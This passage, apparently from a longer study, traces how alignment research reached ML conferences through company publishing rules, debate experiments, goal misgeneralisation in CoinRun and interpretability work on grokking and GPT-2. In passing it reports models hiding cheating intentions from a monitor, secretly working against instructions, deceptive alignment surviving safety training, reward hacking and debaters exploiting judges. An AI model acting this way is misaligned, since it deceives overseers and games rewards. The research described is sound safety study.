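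In December 2025 OpenAI added a blog for alignment research. The first post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper, and says that the company would not otherwise have published some of this work. In *Announcing*, a forum post about the launch, a member of the alignment team explained that the team had been doing more safety research than the author had expected on joining that January, but that much of it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and that most researchers at the company weren't on LessWrong.

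DeepMind's safety researchers instead solved the same problem by posting most of their informal work directly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Neither site competes much with conferences, since both mainly take material that reviewers would have rejected. The contrast does suggest that OpenAI's team had weaker ties to the older alignment community than DeepMind's did.

Six prominent works from 2025, three from each company, show how the teams released more substantial research. The sample is hand-picked, so it can't be used to estimate a rate of conference acceptance. OpenAI's researchers released all three of theirs as preprints. In March they showed that one model could catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning, and that punishing the cheating model for such reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. In June they examined how training on bad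 advice in a narrow area led to bad behaviour more broadly, and traced the shift to features inside the model. In September, with Apollo Research, they tested whether training could stop models from secretly working against their instructions.

The first of DeepMind's three is "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a 145-page report with Shah as first author. It came out on April 2, the day after the *Financial Times* story, and was far too long for a conference. In May the team posted a set of tests for whether models could get around oversight or work out facts about their own situation. The third, MONA, appeared as a preprint in January and at ICML that summer. It describes a way to train an AI so that it has no incentive to learn multi-step plans for cheating, and tests the method on three small tasks, one of them a gridworld. Much like the 2017 paper on human preferences,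 MONA compares a new method with a baseline and shows an improvement.

Several of the six papers describe faults in the companies' own models, the sort of result that tighter rules might have been expected to stop. Their publication shows that the restrictions were not a general ban on safety research, but it doesn't reveal what the companies held back.

The teams were too small to account for the rise in safety papers. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams searched company websites and arXiv and found 80 safety papers by OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic from January 2022 to July 2024, or about 31 a year. If the companies had sent all of them to the three main conferences, they could have supplied a large part of the 48 safety papers accepted in 2022, but the same yearly number would be about 4% of the 744 accepted in 2025. Company teams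 may have mattered a good deal when the field was small, and they gave other researchers methods and models to work with, but most of the later authors worked elsewhere.

### Commercial secrets and dangerous knowledge

OpenAI once clearly distinguished secrecy for private benefit from secrecy for safety. On an early "About" page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI said that it published at top machine learning conferences and would not keep information private for private benefit, but that it expected to create formal processes for withholding technologies when there were safety concerns. In its 2018 charter, it also predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy in the same sentence.

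Safety research is hard to classify because a method that makes a model safer can also make it sell better. Delaney and colleagues give the example of learning from human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique but which also made chatbots more helpful. A rival could have used the InstructGPT paper to build a competing product, so a company that worried only about competition would have had good reason not to publish the paper.

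Some results are also dangerous because an account of how a safeguard detects attacks may help an attacker avoid it. Delaney and colleagues therefore think that some work on robustness, which means keeping a model well behaved under attack or in unfamiliar situations, is safer unpublished, whereas research on how models work internally poses few problems. They mention two other reasons for not publishing: foreign governments might use the results, and writing a paper takes a lot of work.

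These reasons would leave different gaps in the published record. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about the inner workings of models, and 10 about robustness. Only one was about deliberately training misbehaving models for study, and none were about controlling models that might be working against their developers. The last two subjects are also rare in the conference proceedings. Secrecy could explain the gap, but both subjects were new in 2024, and Delaney and colleagues doubted that companies had much incentive to study deliberately misbehaving models.

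Under Carlini's rule, a company may keep secret how it trains the best model and designs products, because that work isn't research. It should publish its safety work, because every company needs safety and none yet knows how to achieve it, so safety should not be a competitive advantage. Carlini believed that Anthropic followed this rule, but admitted having received special assurances from the company. The rule is harder to apply to a flaw in a product that is already on sale. Publishing the flaw helps other researchers, but it also embarrasses the company and may help attackers for a while. According to the newspaper, DeepMind's rules made papers about such flaws harder to publish. An employee who is told that a paper is too sensitive may be unable to tell whether the company was worried about attackers or embarrassment.

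Who a company allows to see its unpublished work can indicate why it is withholding it. A company that fears misuse can still share its findings in confidence with an outside evaluator or a rival's safety team. One that fears competition will object to sharing them with the rival, and one that fears embarrassment may object to sharing them with either.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three said he had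 taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and did not say what the sensitive information was.

The dispute may affect conference papers, although it did not involve them. Researchers who have seen colleagues dismissed over what they told an approved evaluator could reasonably become more cautious about what they put in submissions, even if the written publishing rules stay the same.

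## Debate and goal misgeneralisation, two ideas that became experiments

If alignment researchers went to conferences because new AI systems made their questions testable, an idea should circulate first as an argument and reach the proceedings soon after a system good enough to test it appears. Two ideas from 2018 and 2019, debate and goal misgeneralisation, are old enough to check this. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a weaker judge, who decides which of them is right. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers had to wait nearly five years for models that could debate well in ordinary language, but they could test goal misgeneralisation much sooner, on small programs that play video games.

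### Two AIs and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI on tasks that people can't judge directly. Two AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The AI trains by playing against copies of itself, as Go programs do.

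The debate proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge doesn't hear every argument about both places. A short debate between two strong players can therefore settle a question that would otherwise require an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments.

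Irving and colleagues compared this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory that a computer needs to solve them. A judge with no help can settle the questions in a class called P, those it can answer quickly. If an AI suggests a solution, the judge can also settle those in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. Now let Alice make a statement *x* about a question *q*, and let Bob reply with *y*. Alice can win if

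there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

where H is the judge's decision and 1 means that Alice wins. Each further pair of turns adds another "there is" and another "for every". If longer questions can have longer debates, perfect debaters can lead a quick judge to the right answer on anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

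For example, suppose Alice states the number of primes below a million. A judge who has no time to count them can ask her for the number in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy, because it assumes perfect players and a judge who applies the rules without error.

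"AI safety via debate" included one machine learning experiment, which used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A small neural network, the judge, was trained to identify a digit from a few random pixels of the pen stroke. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other committed to a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six or four. An image counted as a success only if the honest player won against each of the nine false digits. This happened on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the dishonest player did not have to commit to one false digit, the figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

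A search program with full access to the judge chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations, so the players in this game did not learn anything. Part of the judge's improvement came from seeing more informative pixels, since an honest player with no opponent would presumably have helped even more. Still, the experiment shows that a dishonest player couldn't undo most of the honest player's help when neither side could lie about the evidence.

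Later papers still cite *AI safety via debate* as a preprint. It had a theorem and an experiment with a clear baseline, so it looked more like a conference paper than most alignment work of its time. Its authors were established researchers at OpenAI who had little need to submit it to a conference, and they may never have done so.

### Debates between people

Irving and colleagues ultimately wanted to test debate in natural language, but dialogue systems were still far from human performance. They suggested using people as debaters in the meantime, and built a website where two players argued about whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the picture, and each player could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, though these were informal games.

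Finding a judge weaker than the debaters was also hard, because existing AIs were worse than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better reasoning. Many later experiments did the same.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) lists the studies that came next, most of which used human debaters. In 2020 Beth Barnes described one problem on the Alignment Forum. A dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that the honest one knows it contains a mistake but can't say where. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two workshop papers in which people argued over hard reading-comprehension questions, for one turn in one study and two in the other. Neither kind of debate helped the judges. In 2023 Julian Michael and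 colleagues hid the text from the judges and found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when GPT-4 took their place.

Meanwhile, language models had become good enough for related experiments. In November 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who chatted with an unreliable language model did better on difficult tasks than either the model or people alone. Bowman and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that researchers could study the supervision of superhuman AI with existing models.

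### A story that the judge can't read

Khan and colleagues got debate to work with language models on both sides. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, and the debaters could quote the story. A simple program checked each quotation against the text and marked it as verified or unverified.

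Khan and colleagues compared debate with two baselines. In the first, the judge saw only the question and the two answers. In the second, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases.

| What the judge had | Language model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
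| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | About 89%, from an earlier study |

When a language model was the judge, debate closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story. Khan and colleagues selected the 21 human judges from a group of 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. When human judges were wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

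Khan and colleagues made some debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Training by debate would reward persuasion, so these results were encouraging for the 2018 proposal.

All four pressures could have influenced this paper. Khan, who led it, had a doctoral award from University College London and support from the Effective Ventures Fund. MATS paid two of the other main authors for part of the project, and several co-authors worked at Anthropic.

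### Taking the hidden text away

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) objected in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that a judge who can't read the text has an artificial handicap. A superhuman AI would also reason better than its supervisors, and quotations wouldn't make up for that. The researchers also noted that in the earlier paper's appendix, judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so debate may have helped mainly by giving judges evidence.

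Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each, making about five million calls to language models. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In the other six, the judge had everything the debaters had. Five of these covered subjects including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the sixth added images. The debaters were instances of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and each of four models of different strength served as judge. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2024.

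Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. On tasks with a hidden text, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than when answering alone, though a judge who could read the text did better still. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse after reading a debate.

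In a more realistic version, the AI chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden. When a second AI argued against it, judges caught far more of its wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of its correct ones. Catching mistakes probably matters more for training, because a judge who rewards a wrong answer teaches the AI to repeat it.

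In 2026 two groups examined when debate helps if the judge can see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of strong debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution and another criticised it or agreed with it. Compared with consultancy, debate raised a standard score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation fits the data, but with only five pairs it remains a hypothesis. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, which fits poorly with a theory that long exchanges make debate powerful.

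*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) returned to human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, though guessing between two answers would give 50%. Consultancy gave no improvement. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance.

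The 2018 proposal was about training, which these four experiments left out, but other researchers have now begun to try it. Carro and colleagues describe work by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton and other researchers with the first evidence, from the same year, that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

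### From learned goals to a coin

Goal misgeneralisation also began as an argument. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), written with MIRI's support, described a gap between what engineers train an AI to do and what it ends up pursuing. The paper defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is a search of this kind, since it looks for a network that scores well on the engineers' measure. The network it finds might also be an optimiser, with its own objective. The paper called such a network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

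Hubinger and colleagues drew an analogy with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced brains that pursue other things, so that some people decide not to have children. They used "outer alignment" for the match between what the engineers want and what they measure, and "inner alignment" for the match between that measure and the network's own objective. They warned most strongly about deceptive alignment, in which a network does well in training only because doing so serves some other goal.

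One of their examples nearly described an experiment. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might look for the doors or skilfully seek out the red objects. They did not run this test, although researchers could easily have trained an agent to navigate simple mazes in 2019.

The test came from newcomers Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch, Lee Sharkey and Jacob Pfau, who were brought together by the AI Safety Camp, a programme that puts people into small research teams. Langosco and Koch had each thought of demonstrating goal misgeneralisation, and Sharkey suggested using Procgen, a set of simple video games that OpenAI had released in December 2019 to test whether agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The team also used two ideas already circulating in the alignment community, a maze from Hubinger and a game of keys and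 chests that Matthew Barnett had described on the Alignment Forum. The camp and Open Philanthropy funded the work.

The clearest result in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; published at ICML 2022) came from the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

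The failure became much rarer when the coin's position varied in as few as 2% of the training levels, and rarer still with more variation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment but varied the coin's position in a different way. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The failure in the maze was harder to fix, because agents kept heading for the top right corner, where they had learned to find cheese, until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

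In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in levels where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's behaviour. In the first, the agent is pursuing some goal. In the second, it is a "device" that follows fixed rules with no goal. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

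P(behaviour | agent with a goal) > P(behaviour | device)

In a small gridworld test, the calculated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a program that walked steadily to the place where the goal used to be, but only 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is practical only in small worlds because it requires comparing every goal the agent might have.

Researchers have kept reusing these games. *CoinRun* (2023) proposed a fix for the coin problem, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested another training method on the maze and keys-and-chests games. Later experiments used language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close counterpart of the CoinRun game, in which a language model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct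 answer was always A. The model learned to choose answers by position, much as the game-playing agent had learned to head for the end of the level. This change in behaviour also appeared on questions outside its training data.

### How long each experiment waited

The table compares the three main conference papers. Its fourth column gives the date of the first public version.

| Paper | Original argument | System it used | First public version | Conference deadline |
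|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | May 2018 | GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023 | February 2024 | February 2024 |
| Kenton and colleagues | May 2018 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | July 2024 | May 2024 |
| Langosco and colleagues | June 2019 | Procgen games, December 2019 | May 2021 | January 2022 |

The timing of the debate research fits the testability explanation well. Researchers wrote down in 2018 what they wanted to test and why they couldn't, and conference papers followed within months of the release of the models they used. Even counting from the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, the first paper took less than a year. But a capable model wasn't enough by itself. Michael and colleagues had no success with GPT-4, and the later result also depended on checked quotations and on choosing the best of many arguments.

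Goal misgeneralisation fits less well, because new language models played no part in the experiment. Procgen was available about 17 months before the first public version, and simpler mazes had existed for years. Researchers lacked the time or the inclination, and a few interested people ran the experiment once a training programme had put them in a team.

The goal misgeneralisation experiments did not immediately lead to a main-track paper. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in June 2021 (jbkjr is Koch's username). Koch and Langosco hoped that the examples would help convince machine learning researchers that the problem was real. The ICML site for 2021 also lists a short version, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey), probably from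 a workshop. The full paper reached the proceedings a year later, after David Krueger had joined. Krueger, who would soon urge other alignment researchers to publish at conferences, proposed the formal definition and another maze experiment, and did much of the writing.

### Whether researchers chose what they could publish

A sceptic could explain the same history by researchers' need to publish rather than by testability. On this reading, they searched the alignment literature for ideas they could turn into papers and dropped the rest. QuALITY and Procgen were benchmarks that reviewers already trusted. The two studies in which debate failed to help appeared at workshops, while the clear success got into ICML. The ICML paper on goal misgeneralisation put mesa-optimisation, the idea that had started the discussion, in its related work section.

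The wish to publish seems to have affected the presentation of these experiments more than the choice of question. Irving and colleagues had no AI that could out-think a person, so in 2018 they proposed hiding information from the judge, in a paper that never appeared at a conference. Barnett and Hubinger had proposed their games to other alignment researchers. Langosco and colleagues had run their main experiments before Krueger joined. Between the forum post and the ICML paper, they replaced "objective robustness failure" with "goal misgeneralisation", a term Shah had suggested, and added a formal definition and further tests, but they did not change CoinRun.

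Debate researchers also moved towards harder versions of their question, even when this made the results less impressive. In 2024, another study in which debaters could read a text hidden from the judge would have been easier to get accepted. Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text from most of their tasks and found that debate had little or no advantage there over having the judge answer directly, but NeurIPS still accepted the paper. However, a large laboratory can make a mixed result convincing by running five million model calls, and a student with two small negative studies may still have to settle for workshops.

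The sceptic has a stronger case about what was left out. Nobody in 2021 could test deceptive alignment on an agent that plays CoinRun, because such an agent has no representation of its own training. Hubinger returned to the subject in a January 2024 preprint with a large group of co-authors. They trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the deception survived safety training. Language models had made deceptive alignment testable by then, but papers that deliberately train models to misbehave have remained rare in the conference proceedings.

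### Whether the experiments answered the original question

Critics can object that both lines of work replaced a hard question with an easier one. For debate, the hard question is whether people could supervise an AI that reasons better than they do and has been trained to win arguments. Khan and colleagues accepted that their debaters differed from the judge only in what they could read, and that the models' earlier training favoured honesty, so those arguing for the wrong answer may have lied unconvincingly. The debates also relied on checked quotations, without which a dishonest debater could have invented a different story. They replied that useful debates will probably depend on evidence the judge can verify, such as trusted sources or experimental data, so the quotations were a reasonable stand-in.

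Kenton and colleagues made a larger concession: the theory of debate offers guarantees only for AIs that have finished training in the game, while theirs were following written instructions to play a part. They thought it sensible to check how judges cope with debates before paying for such training. They also suspected that their AI judges had little practice at judging, since developers train models far more to answer questions than to referee arguments. They called it a key uncertainty whether people could follow a debate between superhuman AIs. Experiments on today's models cannot fully settle that question, but the newer studies do address the lack of training.

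One complaint about the goal misgeneralisation work is that the CoinRun result is trivial. If the coin is always at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from training which goal its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues agreed that the failure is unavoidable in such a case unless the agent happens to favour the intended goal. The same was true of their basic maze, where the cheese was always in the corner. But in two other tests the goals were not equivalent. In one, collecting keys was only a rough proxy for opening chests. In the other, they varied the cheese's position slightly during training, and the agent still preferred the corner. They also argued that complex tasks contain many such proxies, so designers may be unable to find and rule out every one.

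The more serious objection is that CoinRun measures only what an agent does, while Hubinger and colleagues had asked what happens inside a network. An agent could run to the right because it is searching for ways to reach the end of the level, or because it has learned a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues wrote that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesaoptimization". They saw goal misgeneralisation as a separate problem, dangerous whether or not the agent is searching, and chose a term that would connect it with existing research on how AI systems cope with unfamiliar data.

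Langosco and colleagues also looked a little way inside the agent's network, which has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how well things are going. The second part gave its highest estimates when the agent was near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall passable. The agent reached it in 114 cases and went through every time, moving away from the place the second part rated most highly. The two parts had learned different wrong goals. To find out whether either was searching for anything, someone would have to work out what the network was computing.

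## Mechanistic interpretability inside and outside the conferences

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained neural network is computing. They pick out the parts that seem to produce some behaviour, then check their explanation by switching parts off or changing their outputs. They can do this on existing models, which makes the subject about as testable as alignment research gets. But testability can't explain why some of its best-known researchers publish on their own website while others with very similar results submit to ICLR or NeurIPS.

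### From Distill to Anthropic's website

Chris Olah, who has no university degree, became known for illustrated explanations of neural networks on his blog. He helped found Distill, an online machine learning journal with interactive diagrams. Michael Nielsen (2017) announced its launch in March 2017 on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and complained that most academic journals were stuck in the early 1900s. Like other journals, Distill used outside reviewers, but it also let readers raise objections in public.

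Distill was partly an attempt to change what counts in an academic career. Distill (2018) described its main service as legitimising unusual kinds of research. An author who spent months on an interactive explanation would have a journal article to show for it. In July 2021 the editors announced a hiatus, which became indefinite, and admitted that this plan had failed. They thought open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that publication in Distill made no difference to conservative ones.

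The editors were also exhausted. For some early articles, they had spent more than 50 hours helping authors whose work they might then have to reject. Few other people wanted to do this kind of work, so the editors wrote many articles themselves, which critics saw as a sign of corruption. Distill (2021) concluded that most authors would do better to publish on their own websites, where they could move quickly, choose any format and ask people they knew for comments. The editors accepted that peer review helps junior researchers who have nobody else to give them feedback, but doubted that journals were the best way to provide that feedback.

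Olah and colleagues had published a series in Distill called Circuits, which analysed the components of a network that recognises images. In December 2021 he and others at Anthropic, which he had co-founded that year, began a successor for language models, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They said they chose its format because interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles.

In Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Nelson Elhage and colleagues analysed very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They identified a kind they called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will follow it again.

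The site also carries rougher work. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Anthropic's team asked readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and included small points it was unlikely ever to write up as a paper. The team also publishes very long articles there, including two in March 2025 on how to trace the steps by which a language model reaches an answer. Willison (2025), a software developer, was delighted that both were web pages with interactive diagrams instead of PDFs. For a conference, the team would have had to cut the main text of each to roughly nine pages.

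These are good reasons, but most of them also apply to students, who can build web pages too. A student who published only on a web page would miss out on a conference paper for their CV, which Anthropic's staff can more easily do without.

### How a network learned to add

Neel Nanda co-authored the Thread's early papers. According to AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan's interview podcast, Nanda did several research internships after graduating from Cambridge, then worked with Olah at Anthropic before leaving to do independent research. In August 2022 he published *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on the Alignment Forum. In grokking, a puzzle that OpenAI researchers had reported that January, a network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, then suddenly gets the new ones right after much more training.

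Nanda studied addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37. He trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

By examining the network's weights, Nanda found that it had learned to add with trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, so that *a* becomes 2π*ka*/113 for some whole number *k*, called a frequency. It then combines the sines and cosines of two angles to get those of their sum, using rules such as

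cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly a weighted sum, over several frequencies, of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer. The network needs several frequencies because a single one leaves near-ties. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998. The network in the main experiment used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

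In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this account by deleting frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any of the five made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything else reduced its error by 70%, as one would expect if the rest was mostly noise.

They then followed the five frequencies through training. The network started building the general method after about 1,400 passes through the data and had largely built it by 9,400, when it was still failing on new sums. It suddenly improved when it lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method. The probable cause was weight decay, a part of training that pushes all the network's weights towards zero. The general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it.

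### The forum post and the paper

The post and the ICLR paper describe the same algorithm but emphasize different things. In the post, Nanda argued that grokking was an example of a phase change, a sudden improvement during training, and speculated that large models go through phase changes constantly. If so, a dangerous ability such as deception might appear with little warning. He marked how confident he was in each part, listed many ideas for further research and advertised for an assistant. He also admitted that he had started the project on holiday because he found the puzzle gripping, and thought of its relevance to alignment afterwards.

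*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* is organised around progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden jump in performance. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, suggested this framing. Lawrence Chan, a doctoral student there, did much of the technical writing and checked whether the analysis held for networks with other designs, random starting points and prime numbers. The team moved some of the speculation to an appendix. They submitted the paper under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", an ICLR category that included AI safety, fairness, privacy and interpretability. Nanda and colleagues gave a talk on it at the 2023 conference, an opportunity most accepted papers don't get.

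Nanda later wrote that he thought the submission had made the ideas, experiments and writing much better, mainly thanks to Chan, and had made the work more respectable and easier to cite. But he found academic conventions tedious and was glad that Chan had done almost all the work of meeting them. He guessed that less than half of the paper's value in drawing people into the field came from ICLR, and that attention on Twitter did more to make people aware of it. The work also helped his career considerably, though he did not say how much of that was due to the conference.

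*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. Later researchers explained grokking as a competition between memorisation and the general method, and correctly predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or go back to memorising. Nanda thinks people overrate the grokking result, because his techniques were specific to this kind of addition and real language models are far harder to analyse.

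### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried something similar on a real language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues identified 26 that are mostly responsible for this prediction.

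Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has already appeared. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested what a head contributed by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences containing three different names, which don't indicate who should receive the drink. To check whether they had found the whole mechanism, they disabled all the name mover heads at once. GPT-2's performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function.

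The researchers therefore set three tests for their circuit, the set of 26 heads. In the whole model, the score for the right name exceeded the score for the wrong one by 3.56, averaged over many sentences. With everything outside the circuit disabled, this gap changed by 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the effect. In the minimality test, every head in the circuit mattered at least slightly.

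The completeness test was harder. If the circuit includes everything relevant, disabling some of its heads, *K*, should have the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. The gap

|*F*(circuit without *K*) − *F*(model without *K*)|

should therefore be small for every choice of *K*. It was small when the researchers chose heads at random or disabled a whole type at once. But when they searched for the worst choice, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original effect. The circuit was missing something.

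Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that repeating both names would cause mistakes, since GPT-2 seemed to pick the name that hadn't been repeated. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" once more had no such effect. They conceded that someone could have found this trick without knowing about the circuit.

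### What the reviewers asked for

ICLR publishes its reviews, and one sceptical reviewer of the Redwood paper criticised how it measured success. The paper said that GPT-2 should complete the sentence with "Mary", but tested only whether the model scored "Mary" above "John". GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test case, reports that the same model succeeds about 80% of the time, presumably because it applies a stricter standard.

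The reviewer also objected to averaging. Suppose the model's scores for two sentences are 2 and 6, and the circuit's are 6 and 2. Both average 4, so the circuit looks perfect although it is wrong by 4 on each sentence. The circuit does much worse if one measures the error sentence by sentence.

The conference's programme chairs asked the authors to be more critical about the work's limitations and to justify or tone down several claims. The authors clarified the definition of the task late in the process and softened some of their stronger statements. The sceptical reviews impressed one person who had helped write the replies and made them more favourable to academic peer review. Alignment researchers might hope to get this kind of expert criticism from a conference.

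Reviewers had less influence on the choice of question. The Redwood team picked a clearly defined task that it expected to be able to explain, an approach it called "streetlight interpretability". It chose the task before anyone reviewed the paper, because it wanted to show that such explanations were possible in a real language model. This also made the paper easier for reviewers to assess.

Neither project had to wait for a more capable AI, since GPT-2 had been available for three years and Nanda's network was tiny. Researchers needed techniques for taking transformers apart to write these conference papers, and many of those techniques came from articles that Anthropic had published on its own site without going through a conference.

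### One method, five papers

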